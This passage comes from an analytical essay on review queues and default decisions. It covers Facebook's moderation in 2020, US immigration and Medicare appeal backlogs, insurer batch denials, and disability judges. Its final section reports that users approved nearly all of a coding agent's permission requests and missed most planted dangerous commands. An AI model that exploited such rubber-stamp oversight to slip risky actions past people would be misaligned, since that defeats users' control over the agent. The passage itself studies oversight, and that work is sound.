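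Facebook also stopped reviewing reports in order of arrival. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explains that software now ranked posts by how harmful they were, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. The software could remove a post without human review if it rated a violation as nearly certain. Reported posts that ranked too low for anyone to read stayed up.

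Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives the number of posts on which the company acted, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning:

| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
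| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 2.3 million | 2.4 million | +4% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 0.9 million | −46% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.5 million | −52% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | −79% |

Facebook gave posts about suicide top priority, yet action on them fell sharply. Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relies heavily on people to review this content. On the press call, he added that people can't easily look at such graphic material at home with their families around. Facebook (2020) told a committee of the British parliament in a letter that most reviewers could work from home by May, but only a small number had returned to the offices where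 they could handle the worst images. This shortage limited how much priority could help.

Losing reviewers also reduced how much the software removed. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, software finds and removes copies of it. If each decision leads to the removal of nine copies, losing 1,000 decisions means 10,000 fewer removals, counting the originals. Facebook said this effect "compounds after a while", according to Silicon Republic (2020).

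Rosen says that reviewers still dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories. The new ranking makes this plausible, but the published counts don't show how harmful the posts were, so they can't confirm it.

### Finding a post is different from deciding about it

Facebook publishes the share of removed posts in each category that its software found before any user reported them. In March, Zuckerberg said he expected little disruption in categories where this share was high, such as terrorism, and more where it was low.

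The prediction was right about terrorism but not about suicide or bullying. Software had been finding about 95% of the posts that Facebook removed for suicide and self-harm, yet the number Facebook acted on fell by almost half. Software had been finding only 16% of the bullying posts, and the number Facebook acted on rose slightly. The published percentages measure how often software found the posts, but a person may still have had to decide what to do about them. To predict the effect of losing reviewers, an operator needs to know how many decisions its software can make without them. The digital rights group EFF complained that Facebook's report did not explain how its software and reviewers divided the work.

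Software could make many of the decisions about hate speech. The number of removed posts that software found first rose from about 8.5 million to 21.4 million, or from 89% to 95% of removals, while the number that users reported first stayed at roughly one million. Rosen attributes the growth to better detection in English and more automation in English, Spanish and Burmese. It is unclear how many of the extra removals were mistakes, because Facebook had largely stopped taking appeals.

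### Appeals that nobody could make

Instagram, which Facebook owns, had no appeals in the second quarter of 2020. Users could still register disagreement, but staff looked at these responses in aggregate and didn't reopen individual cases.

EFF points out that in the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about a million posts for child nudity or sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed 481,000 and restored ten. At the earlier rate, it would have restored about 7,800. The number of mistaken removals may have been higher or lower than that, since the mix of removed posts also changed, but it is unlikely to have been only ten.

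Looking at complaints in aggregate did correct some mistakes. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, up from 199,200 in the first. None of the 533,000 followed an appeal, so EFF's figures don't support its conclusion that appeals explain why Instagram restored so few by comparison. More likely, staff noticed a few large errors, such as a faulty rule that had removed many similar posts. Looking at complaints in aggregate would probably miss a single wrongly removed video, such as one documenting a war crime, which is the kind of loss that worries EFF most.

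Low restoration figures therefore mean little when appeals are closed. YouTube's figures look worse than Instagram's partly because its users could complain.

### Why the two platforms differed

YouTube said it considered missing a harmful video worse than wrongly removing an acceptable one. It removed videos without human review, although the earlier calculation suggested that a platform would rather leave unread posts up if other people bore most of the damage. Perhaps YouTube feared that governments and advertisers would blame it for harmful videos during an emergency. Waiving strikes also made wrongful removals less harmful, which strengthened the case for removing videos unread.

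An operator can refuse cases automatically only if its software can pick out the ones to refuse. Facebook had software that could do this for much hate speech, and removals rose. It relied more on people to find posts about suicide and self-injury, so without them it acted on fewer of these posts, and more probably stayed up. The severity of the harm can't explain this difference, because few posts are more dangerous than those that encourage suicide.

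Closing appeals had more effect on how long mistakes lasted than on whether Facebook initially removed a post or left it up. In the same months, Facebook in effect approved reported posts by leaving them up unread, and rejected appeals by keeping posts down without a hearing.

### What else changed that spring

Comparing two quarters can't separate the loss of reviewers from everything else that changed in 2020. People stuck at home spent more time online, and Zuckerberg said calls on WhatsApp and Messenger had more than doubled. Silicon Republic reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children saw 106% more suspected cases in March than a year before. An increase in harmful posts would by itself have increased removals, so it can't explain why removals fell in some categories. If harmful posts did become more common, the falls understate how much Facebook missed.

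Facebook also expanded its automated hate speech detection during both quarters, so removals might have risen even with every reviewer at work. Its count for suicide and self-injury content had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo (2020), to 1.7 million in the next quarter, when the offices were closed for only the last two weeks. That drop was larger than the one after the closure, so the closure may not explain all of the later drop.

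The recovery is stronger evidence that the shortage of reviewers caused the fall. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, reports that the number of suicide and self-injury posts acted on at Instagram rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and the number for child nudity and exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Both returned to about their earlier level. As with the appeals court that lost judges and later regained them, few other causes would explain both the fall and the recovery. But Facebook's reviewing capacity was still below normal, and better software may have contributed to the recovery.

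Removal counts also don't measure how much harm people saw. The best measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. Facebook stopped calculating it for violence and nudity in the second quarter because it prioritized removing posts. It first published prevalence for hate speech in the third quarter, at 10 or 11 views in every 10,000, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the extra removals had reduced prevalence.

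### A temporary rule that stayed

Facebook didn't return to its old system when reviewers came back. In August 2020, King and Gotimer announced that software would handle more posts first in every category, and that reviewers would be less likely to see reports of minor violations that weren't spreading widely. Reviewers would spend more time on appeals and on checking the software.

Three years later, Facebook was still telling some users that it couldn't review their reports because of high volume, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Its parent company, Meta, declined to say how many reports this affected. The Axios reporter had flagged a number of anti-transgender comments on her own post, and Facebook removed none of them. After she contacted its press office, it removed all but three. The removed comments included at least one that it had earlier declined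 to review. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a comment can break the rules and stay up because nobody reviews it.

YouTube's mistakes may have been easier to notice than Facebook's. Creators could appeal when YouTube removed their videos, and YouTube could see that half of those appeals succeeded. When a report to Facebook went unread, the user had less evidence of a mistake, and Facebook had no count of the harmful posts it left up. This may partly explain why YouTube soon returned to human reviewers while Facebook kept its new default.

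European law now restricts both defaults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content diligently and let users contest removals, and platforms can't decide those complaints by software alone. A quarter without appeals, like Instagram's in 2020, would be hard to reconcile with these rules. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision, and an estimate of their software's error rate. Meta (2025) is the latest in its series of such reports for Facebook in the EU and covers January to June 2025, though Meta can't always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

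Reversal rates in these reports have the same weakness as YouTube's, because they cover only contested decisions. The law also doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a complaint, so a platform with too few reviewers could keep accepting appeals but give most of them only a nominal review.

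## Appeals systems that fell behind

A government agency usually can't suspend appeals for a few months, as Instagram did in 2020, because the law gives people a right to appeal. When its reviewers fall behind, it has to let people wait, settle with them, or change what happens to an appeal that nobody has read. US agencies have tried all three.

### Hospitals waiting for Medicare payments

Hospitals can appeal payments refused by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. At the third of several levels of appeal, an administrative law judge is supposed to decide within 90 days. In the early 2010s, Medicare's outside auditors, who earned a share of whatever they recovered, began refusing many claims for short hospital stays. Hospitals appealed, and the hearing office received several times as many cases each year as its judges could decide. The backlog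 grew to hundreds of thousands of appeals, and waits stretched to years. For a time, the office stopped assigning most new cases to judges.

The auditors created the work that the hearing office had to handle. Generative AI played no part, because people did not use it to write appeals until years later.

Hospitals went without the disputed money until they won, so waiting had the same effect as a denial. A hospital could take an overdue case to the next level of appeal, but that level had a backlog too. The government therefore had little financial reason to hurry.

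In 2014, the government offered hospitals a fixed share of each disputed claim if they withdrew their appeals. A hospital had to settle all its eligible claims together, so it couldn't settle only the weak ones and keep appealing the rest.

Paying a fixed share of every claim is an automatic decision between approval and denial. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 disputed claims of $10,000 each, and a judge would find 60% of them valid. If Medicare pays 60% of every claim, the hospital gets $6 million, the same amount it would have won in full hearings. Each valid claim is underpaid and each invalid one is overpaid, but the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out for a hospital with only one claim, or for a hospital whose claims are much better than average. The method also works only when the thing in dispute can be divided, so it can't be used for deportation orders.

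Settlements removed old cases but didn't help the judges keep up with new ones. The American Hospital Association sued, and a federal judge set yearly targets for reducing the backlog. An appeals court threw out the targets because he hadn't determined whether the government could lawfully meet them. He set new targets in 2018, after Congress had given the hearing office much more money. The office hired judges and cleared the backlog by about 2022.

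Once an office can keep up with new appeals, hiring more judges clears its backlog much faster. Suppose 100,000 appeals are waiting, 30,000 more arrive each year and the judges decide 50,000 a year. Clearing the backlog takes five years. Doubling the number of judges cuts that to 17 months, because all the added capacity goes to old cases.

The court order's effect is hard to separate from those of funding, hiring, settlements and limits on the auditors, which all helped and overlapped. The sequence of events suggests that a target is of little use until an agency has the means to meet it. The recovery came too late for a hospital that had needed its money within 90 days.

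### One member and no written opinion

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of US immigration judges. Both are part of the Justice Department, not the independent federal courts. Between 1992 and 2000, the number of appeals roughly doubled and the backlog tripled to about 64,000, according to *Tsunami Watch on the Coast of Bohemia* (Hethmon, 2006).

The Board began using panels of three members in 1988. From 1999, one member could affirm a judge's decision without writing an opinion if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the legal issues were either settled or minor. At first, this procedure applied only to certain kinds of case. In 2002, the department made single-member review the normal procedure and cut the Board from 23 authorised members to 11.

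The Board was halved while its backlog was growing, but having members decide cases alone instead of in panels of three more than made up for the loss. If a case takes each member equally long, 23 members in panels of three can decide about 7.7 cases in the time that 11 members working alone decide 11. Capacity therefore rises by more than 40%, before counting the time saved on opinions. The department also told members to accept a judge's findings of fact unless these were clearly wrong, which shortened each review further.

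The new procedure also made it easier to affirm a decision than to reverse it. A member could affirm alone and without giving reasons, but reversing usually required a panel of three. Immigrants won a smaller share of their appeals after the reforms, as one would expect if hurried reviewers favour the decision that takes less work. The drop doesn't show how many of the extra losses were mistakes, since the Board was also deciding a different mix of cases as it worked through its backlog.

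An affirmance without an opinion also looks the same whether the member spent an hour or two minutes on the file, so neither the immigrant nor a court can tell whether the review was careful.

### The surge in the federal courts

People who lose at the Board can ask a federal appeals court to review the case. Hethmon's article, which draws on several studies and press reports, describes how sharply these petitions rose:

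- Immigration cases made up 3% of all federal appeals in 2001 and 14.4% in 2003.
- In the Ninth Circuit, they rose from roughly 900 in 2001 to 6,000 in 2004.
- In the Second Circuit, they rose by 1,400%, and by September 2005 the court had stopped hearing oral argument in asylum cases.

By Huang's evidence, this flood also led the judges in those two circuits to overturn fewer civil decisions.

Petitions to the courts were still growing in 2005, when they had reached about five times their level before 2002. Critics said that the Board had dumped its backlog on the courts, and Stephen Yale-Loehr, a law professor, compared the reform to squeezing a balloon. The backlog does not seem to explain the whole surge, however, because the surge should have ended once the Board had worked through its old cases.

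The larger cause was that the share of people who went to court after losing rose from 5% to 30%, according to the Justice Department. Suppose the Board used to reject 1,000 appeals a month and now rejects 1,500. If 5% still went to court, petitions would rise from 50 to 75 a month, but at 30% they would rise to 450. People may have been less willing to accept a decision that came without reasons, though some probably petitioned to delay deportation, and these counts don't distinguish between the two motives.

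Hethmon is an unlikely critic of the reforms, as he was a lawyer for groups that want less immigration. He argues that the Board achieved what it set out to do, and blames the crisis in the courts partly on the judges' wish to protect their own powers and partly on badly drafted immigration law. He also notes that federal courts upheld the short procedure in all 13 reported cases he examined, although those rulings don't show that it saved more work than it created.

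If unexplained decisions raise the share of people who petition a court by 25 percentage points, every four appeals create one extra court case. The government as a whole then saves work only if a court case takes less than four times the effort the Board saved on each appeal. Federal appeals courts normally sit in panels of three judges, and government lawyers have to argue each case, so the reforms may well have created more work than they saved. The Board's own statistics wouldn't have shown this. Consultants had judged the pilot project "an unqualified success" in 2001, before the surge began.

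### 170,000 appeals and 15 members

The Board's backlog grew from 35,837 appeals in fiscal 2017 to 325,774 in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to Gazeta News' *Nova regra muda prazos na corte de imigração dos EUA* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026), from the outlet's automated newsroom, gives the same figures and adds that 169,538 appeals arrived in fiscal 2026.

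These numbers and the backlog a year earlier give a rough estimate of the Board's capacity. The News International's *US judge blocks Trump bid to fast-track immigration appeal dismissals*, which relays a Reuters report, puts the earlier backlog at 202,946. The backlog therefore grew by about 123,000 in a year when about 170,000 appeals arrived, so the Board finished only about 47,000. It received 3.6 times as many appeals as it finished. At about 47,000 a year, an appeal at the back of the queue would wait about seven years. The estimate assumes that the department counted pending appeals the same way in both years.

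The Board has 15 permanent members, according to Common Dreams' *In Latest Blow to Trump's Mass Deportation Plan, Judge Blocks Overhaul* (2026). If output rose in proportion to membership, the Board would need about 55 members to keep up, and about 90 to also clear the backlog in three years. It might need fewer if the department hired more lawyers to help them.

Much of the load comes from the same department. The Rio Times lists about 537,000 deportation orders in fiscal 2026 for five nationalities alone. When immigration judges decide more cases, more people can appeal. Some immigrants may have used AI to write their appeals, but the number of decisions is enough to explain 170,000 appeals without it, so the Board's troubles are evidence about queues rather than AI.

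### Dismissal unless the Board votes to hear the case

The department responded on 6 February with an interim rule, the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). Newsmax's *DOJ Rule Could Cut Immigration Appeals Board Caseload* (2026) reports the department's reasoning that the Board has too many appeals to review each one fully, and does not need to. Under the rule, the Board dismisses an appeal within 15 days of filing unless a majority of its members vote to hear it. A dismissal makes the judge's decision final.

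| | Reforms of 1999–2002 | Rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals waiting | About 64,000 in 2000 | 325,774 in September 2026 |
| Members | Cut from 23 to 11 | 15 |
| Normal outcome | One member reviews the case and can affirm without an opinion | One member dismisses the appeal |
| Condition for ending a case without an opinion | The member finds the result correct | The Board hasn't voted to hear the appeal |
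| Fuller review | A panel of three, for listed reasons | A majority vote of the Board |

The 2002 procedure was a fast review, at least on paper, because a member had to conclude that the judge had reached the right result. Under the 2026 rule, an appeal can fail by default, without anyone having formed a view on whether the judge was right.

The vote gives little protection at this volume. About 680 appeals arrive per working day. If all 15 members reviewed every appeal and did nothing else, they would have about 42 seconds for each. Staff would presumably choose a few appeals for the members to consider, so the staff would make the real decision. According to Common Dreams, the interim rule also allowed the Board to dismiss a case before receiving the record, in which case members would lack information as well as time.

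The rule limits appeals in two other ways. It cuts the filing deadline from 30 days to 10 in most cases, and anyone who leaves an argument out of the first notice of appeal cannot raise it later. The final version keeps the 30-day deadline for asylum claims that a judge has decided on the merits, according to La Opinión's *El DOJ revive el plazo de 10 días para apelar deportaciones* (2026).

### The case for the rule and the case against it

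Supporters of the rule point to the size of the backlog. The Center for Immigration Studies' *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts’ Appellate Efficiency Rule*, from a research group that favours less immigration, argues that the Board should use its limited resources first on the appeals already waiting, and then on new ones that raise novel or complex questions. The department adds that the Board upholds most decisions anyway, so quick dismissal lets people go to federal court without first waiting years.

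This would free a lot of capacity, but the backlog would still take years to clear because the rule applies only to new decisions by immigration judges. If the Board dismissed every new appeal and continued to decide 47,000 cases a year, it would need about seven years to finish the old ones. If it heard one new appeal in 20, it would need eight and a half years.

Another argument, which Newsmax attributes to supporters of stricter enforcement, is that people exploit the appeals system to delay deportation. Queueing theory gives some support to this. In Naor's model, a long wait discourages people from joining a queue because they lose something by waiting. But a pending immigration appeal can hold off deportation, so someone with a weak case may value a long wait more than the decision itself. In that case, the backlog encourages more appeals. Detained people are an exception, since they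 may spend the wait in custody.

Deciding appeals quickly would remove the incentive to file them for delay, whether or not the Board dismissed them. The Board could decide the newest appeals first, so that filing one no longer brought years of delay. With its present capacity, it couldn't decide all 170,000 appeals quickly, and the older cases would wait even longer. Still, the argument about delay supports faster decisions more directly than it supports dismissing appeals unread.

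Critics object first that the deadline is too short. Laura St. John of the Florence Immigrant and Refugee Rights Project, one of the groups that sued, told the court that it can take at least a week to prepare and file an appeal. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026), which trains asylum lawyers, notes that people must also raise the $900 filing fee in that time. It expects particular harm to detainees, people who don't speak English well and those without a lawyer. According to The Rio Times, only 23.4% of people ordered deported in September 2026 had a lawyer when the judge issued the order.

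A short deadline reduces the number of appeals, but it favors people who can act quickly, have money and can get a lawyer. A person whose judge made a serious legal mistake is unlikely to spot it in ten days if she can't read the decision. Software that drafts appeals could help some people meet the deadline, and the Board would then receive some of the appeals that the deadline was meant to prevent.

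The department defends the limit partly by saying that electronic filing is available and that other appeals already have a ten-day deadline. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies replies that those other appeals don't involve asylum, where a mistake can send someone back to persecution. It says the department should have considered improving immigration judges' decisions and adding support staff for the Board. Better decisions would reduce rework, but training judges takes time, and the backlog grew by more than 10,000 appeals a month in fiscal 2026.

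Critics also expect the work to move to the courts again. ILRC (2026), a legal organisation that supports immigrants, argues that this would cost more overall than having the Board do the work. If 30% of people whose appeals were dismissed went to court, as after the 2002 reforms, 170,000 dismissals a year would produce about 51,000 petitions, more than the number of appeals the Board now finishes. At the older rate of 5%, the figure would be 8,500.

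The true figure could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, because most of these immigrants have no lawyer to take their cases to federal court. A small number of petitions might only mean that people had no practical way to contest the dismissals, so it wouldn't show that the dismissals were correct.

### The rule in court

Five legal and social service organisations sued over the interim rule. On 8 March, the day before it was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss struck down its central provisions in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026): the ten-day deadline, the loss of omitted arguments and the default dismissal. He left other parts in place, including a requirement that both sides file their written arguments at the same time.

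According to The News International, Judge Moss wrote that a person appealing under the rule would almost certainly lose before the case began. But he cancelled the provisions because the department hadn't asked for public comment before adopting them, so the judgment doesn't settle whether an agency may dismiss most appeals by default if it follows the correct procedure.

The department then went through that procedure, received 1,615 comments and published a final rule on 17 November, with only minor changes, according to the official summary in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The rule applies to decisions judges issue from 17 December 2026. The department maintains that the comment period has fixed the legal defect, and reports from late November mention no court ruling against the final version. Opponents can still argue that the rule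 is unreasonable or denies people due process, as the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies did in its comment.

The Board may no longer accept late appeals in exceptional circumstances, a safeguard the department had cited in answering objections to the deadline. Navarro (2026), in *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*, reports that the Board ended this exception on 23 November, six days after the department cited it. This needs confirmation, because The Rio Times still described the exception as available on 28 November. If Navarro is right, anyone who misses the 10-day deadline cannot appeal, however strong their case.

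### Medical bills in arbitration

The No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, protects American patients from unexpected bills when a doctor or hospital outside their insurer's network treats them. The insurer and the provider must agree on a price. If they can't, either may go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator chooses one side's offer and normally has 30 business days to decide. The losing side pays the arbitrator's fee, and both sides pay an administrative fee.

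In the first year, providers filed many times the number of disputes that officials had forecast. Arbitrators missed their deadlines, partly because they had to decide whether each dispute was eligible before considering the price. Some bills fall under state law or outside the Act, and others reach arbitration before the parties have negotiated properly. Insurers challenged many disputes on these grounds. An ineligible dispute can take an arbitrator a long time and end without a decision on payment.

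Most of the disputes come from a few large physician groups and from companies that file for providers. They have many similar bills, so they can prepare one argument and use it thousands of times. They can also combine related bills into a single dispute, which spreads the fees across those bills.

Suppose a provider would gain $400 by winning a dispute and has an 80% chance of winning. It pays a $100 administrative fee either way, and the loser pays the arbitrator $500. On average, the provider gains $320 from the dispute, pays the arbitrator $100 and pays the $100 fee, for a net gain of $120. With a 50% chance of winning, it would lose $150 on average, so it wouldn't file. Providers have won most of the disputes that arbitrators decided, so they have good reason to keep filing.

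A higher fee changes this calculation only for small disputes. If the administrative fee in the example rises to $250, the provider loses $30 on average and stops filing. But if it can combine ten such bills, the possible gain is $4,000 and the higher fee hardly matters. The fee therefore deters a small practice with one underpaid bill but not a large company with many.

The government raised the administrative fee sharply for 2023. A federal court in Texas cancelled the increase because officials had skipped public comment, the same defect that undid the interim immigration rule. The government later set a lower fee through the full procedure. The law requires even an overloaded agency to consult the public before it changes people's rights or costs, and the backlog grows in the meantime.

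The default here can favour the side that files. If an insurer doesn't submit an offer and pay its fees in time, the arbitrator accepts the provider's offer. An insurer that can't keep up with thousands of disputes may therefore lose some it could have won, or fail to object to bills that were never eligible. Faster filing by one side can produce automatic approvals even if the arbitrators aren't overloaded.

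AI is a more plausible cause here than in the Medicare or immigration backlogs, because software can find underpaid bills, fill in forms and attach a standard argument. But the surge in filings began in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and ordinary templates and billing databases can handle most of these tasks. The early filings are therefore better evidence of the effects of easy bulk filing than of generative AI. To measure what AI has added since, researchers would need to compare filers before and after they adopted it, as He and colleagues did with programmers.

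## Automatic approval and automatic denial in practice

Overload is only one reason an organisation may decide cases without anyone reading them. Reading may cost it more than it saves, or the person signing may have her own reasons to prefer one answer. A health insurer's bulk refusals, some US judges' approval of nearly all disability claims and programmers' habit of approving whatever actions an AI tool requests look similar but have different causes.

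### Cigna's refusals in batches of fifty

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 75 doctors for two months.

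Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one medically necessary. When a claim arrives, after the patient has had the treatment, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim joins a batch for a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed the refusals without seeing any patient records, and one said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

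Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Cigna had a backlog. Before PxDx, the company paid many of these claims without reading them. Former executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. PxDx made denying a claim almost free, and Cigna switched its default for claims with the wrong code from approval to denial.

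In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that with this change Cigna would refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than an ordinary refusal cost, so refusing these claims was profitable only in batches. Cigna added the test.

Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, told ProPublica that Cigna would have to hire many more medical directors to review each refusal by hand. But choosing not to pay for review is different from being unable to keep up with it. Batch refusal would still have been cheaper if Cigna had received half as many claims.

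### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and a patient who used a provider in Cigna's network shouldn't get a bill. According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually, though up to 50 may arrive together.

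If the 94% approval rate applied in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals were 6% of about five million claims. PxDx would then have approved 4.7 million claims unread in the same two months, which would make it mostly a system of automatic approval. This supports Cigna's account of most claims but doesn't address the complaint about the refused ones. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, told ProPublica that Cigna had previously paid all of these claims, so the change for patients was that some were now refused.

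Cigna also says it has no reason to refuse claims, because the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. Many large US employers do pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle claims. But an insurer that keeps a client's costs down is more likely to keep the client, and Muney was certain that PxDx had increased Cigna's own profits. He estimated the savings at billions of dollars.

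Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for unpaid benefits because they couldn't identify anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the tests or ruled out a system like PxDx. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs. He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate whether care is necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

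In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs call the doctors' signatures rubber-stamping. Cigna replies that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, and that doctors checked the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

The case is still far from a verdict, and neither the speed of the reviews nor their legality has come to trial. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff left in August 2026, so two remain. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October they asked the court to let them represent three million people. Under the dates in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until January 2027 to respond, and the written arguments about the class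 end in March. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### Why refusals rarely come back

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, according to ProPublica. If each appeal over the nerve test cost $300 to handle, the 890 appeals expected each year would cost $267,000, a small part of the $2.4 million saving. If every appeal failed, handling costs would cancel out the saving only once 45% of people appealed.

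Real appeal rates are far below that. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through the federal insurance website. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000 of these refusals, or three in every thousand. Insurers upheld two-thirds of the appealed refusals.

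Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for those refusals were lack of medical necessity, a medical judgment like Cigna's, while a quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A clinic can often fix an administrative problem by sending a new claim, which creates work for the insurer but doesn't count as an appeal, so the appeal rate understates how much work comes back.

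Patients contest refusals more often when they need approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, private insurers that run Medicare plans refused 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all refusals.

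Like the success rate of YouTube's appeals in 2020, the 80.7% isn't an error rate for all refusals. An even more misleading figure comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient needs rehabilitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the "90% error rate" in the headlines is the alleged share of appeals that succeeded, and that the plaintiffs say only 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, a thousand refusals would lead to two appeals, whose results wouldn't show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong.

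When a House committee asked Cigna about PxDx in May 2023, the committee's chair cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals of prior authorization and said it might be illustrative, ProPublica reported. But refusing to pay for a vitamin D test with the wrong code is very different from refusing a surgeon's request to operate, so the reversal rate for PxDx could be much higher or lower.

Even so, refusing requests can shrink a queue because few people appeal. If 11.5% of people appeal, an insurer that refuses 1,000 requests unread has only 115 to review. The insurer avoids the most review work when claims are small, since few people will spend an evening disputing a $100 bill. AI tools that write appeals could lead to more of them, but only from people who know they can appeal. A 2023 KFF survey found that 51% of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to appeal a refusal to a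 government agency or an independent medical expert.

### Disability judges who approved nearly everyone

When the US Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, often after two denials. By the late 2000s, hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a hearing. In 2007, the agency asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, which leaves about three or four hours for each case, and the files can run to hundreds of pages.

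Some judges decided far more cases than that and approved almost all of them. The best known, David Daugherty of West Virginia, decided more than a thousand cases in a year and denied only a handful. He later pleaded guilty to taking money from a lawyer whose clients he had approved. Those payments explain his record better than the theory that overloaded judges say yes, although the record alone would have fitted that theory.

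Other judges also combined very high output with very high allowance rates, and bribery doesn't explain their records. In 2014, the agency's inspector general estimated from a sample of their cases that they had wrongly allowed thousands of claims. Staff of a House committee criticised the agency that year for rewarding the number of decisions over their quality.

The judges' union had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it sued the agency over the target. It said the target pushed judges to award benefits because an award takes less time than a refusal. As with patents, a refusal, unlike an award, needs detailed reasons, and the case can come back for another decision. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2015 because such disputes belonged in the civil service system, and it did not decide whether the target had increased awards.

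Judges with high allowance rates also defended their decisions before Congress. Their best argument is that a high rate isn't an error in itself. Offices generally assign cases in rotation, so if one judge allows 90% and a colleague 50%, the difference probably comes from the judges, not the cases, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

The link between high output and high allowance rates also doesn't prove that pressure caused the awards. Awards are quicker than denials, so judges will finish more cases if they already believe most claimants. The judges with the highest output went well past the agency's target, so the target alone can't explain their pace.

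Later events are better evidence about the backlog, and they suggest that a backlog does not by itself push judges towards approval. The share of hearing cases that ended in an award fell from more than 60% around 2010 to less than half a few years later, while the number of people waiting rose to more than a million. During that time, the agency started to check a sample of awards before paying them and limited how many cases one judge could take. Press reports also made a very high allowance rate embarrassing. The mix of applicants changed too after the 2008 recession, so the checks, limits and publicity may not account for the whole fall.

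### Permission requests from a coding agent

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI developer Anthropic, asks its user for permission before it takes certain actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made automatic approval the default for many subscribers. In this mode, software checks the actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

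A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review if 97% of the requests are safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. A test with planted requests is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor, describes on its blog a test that placed a dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers blocked it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, while the software blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

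That decline occurred without a backlog of requests, though it resembles the effect of an overloaded queue. Each request stops the user's own project until she answers it, so reading carefully prolongs the interruption. After dozens of harmless requests, she also has little reason to expect the next one to matter. Cutting the number of requests would probably help more than giving her extra time for each.

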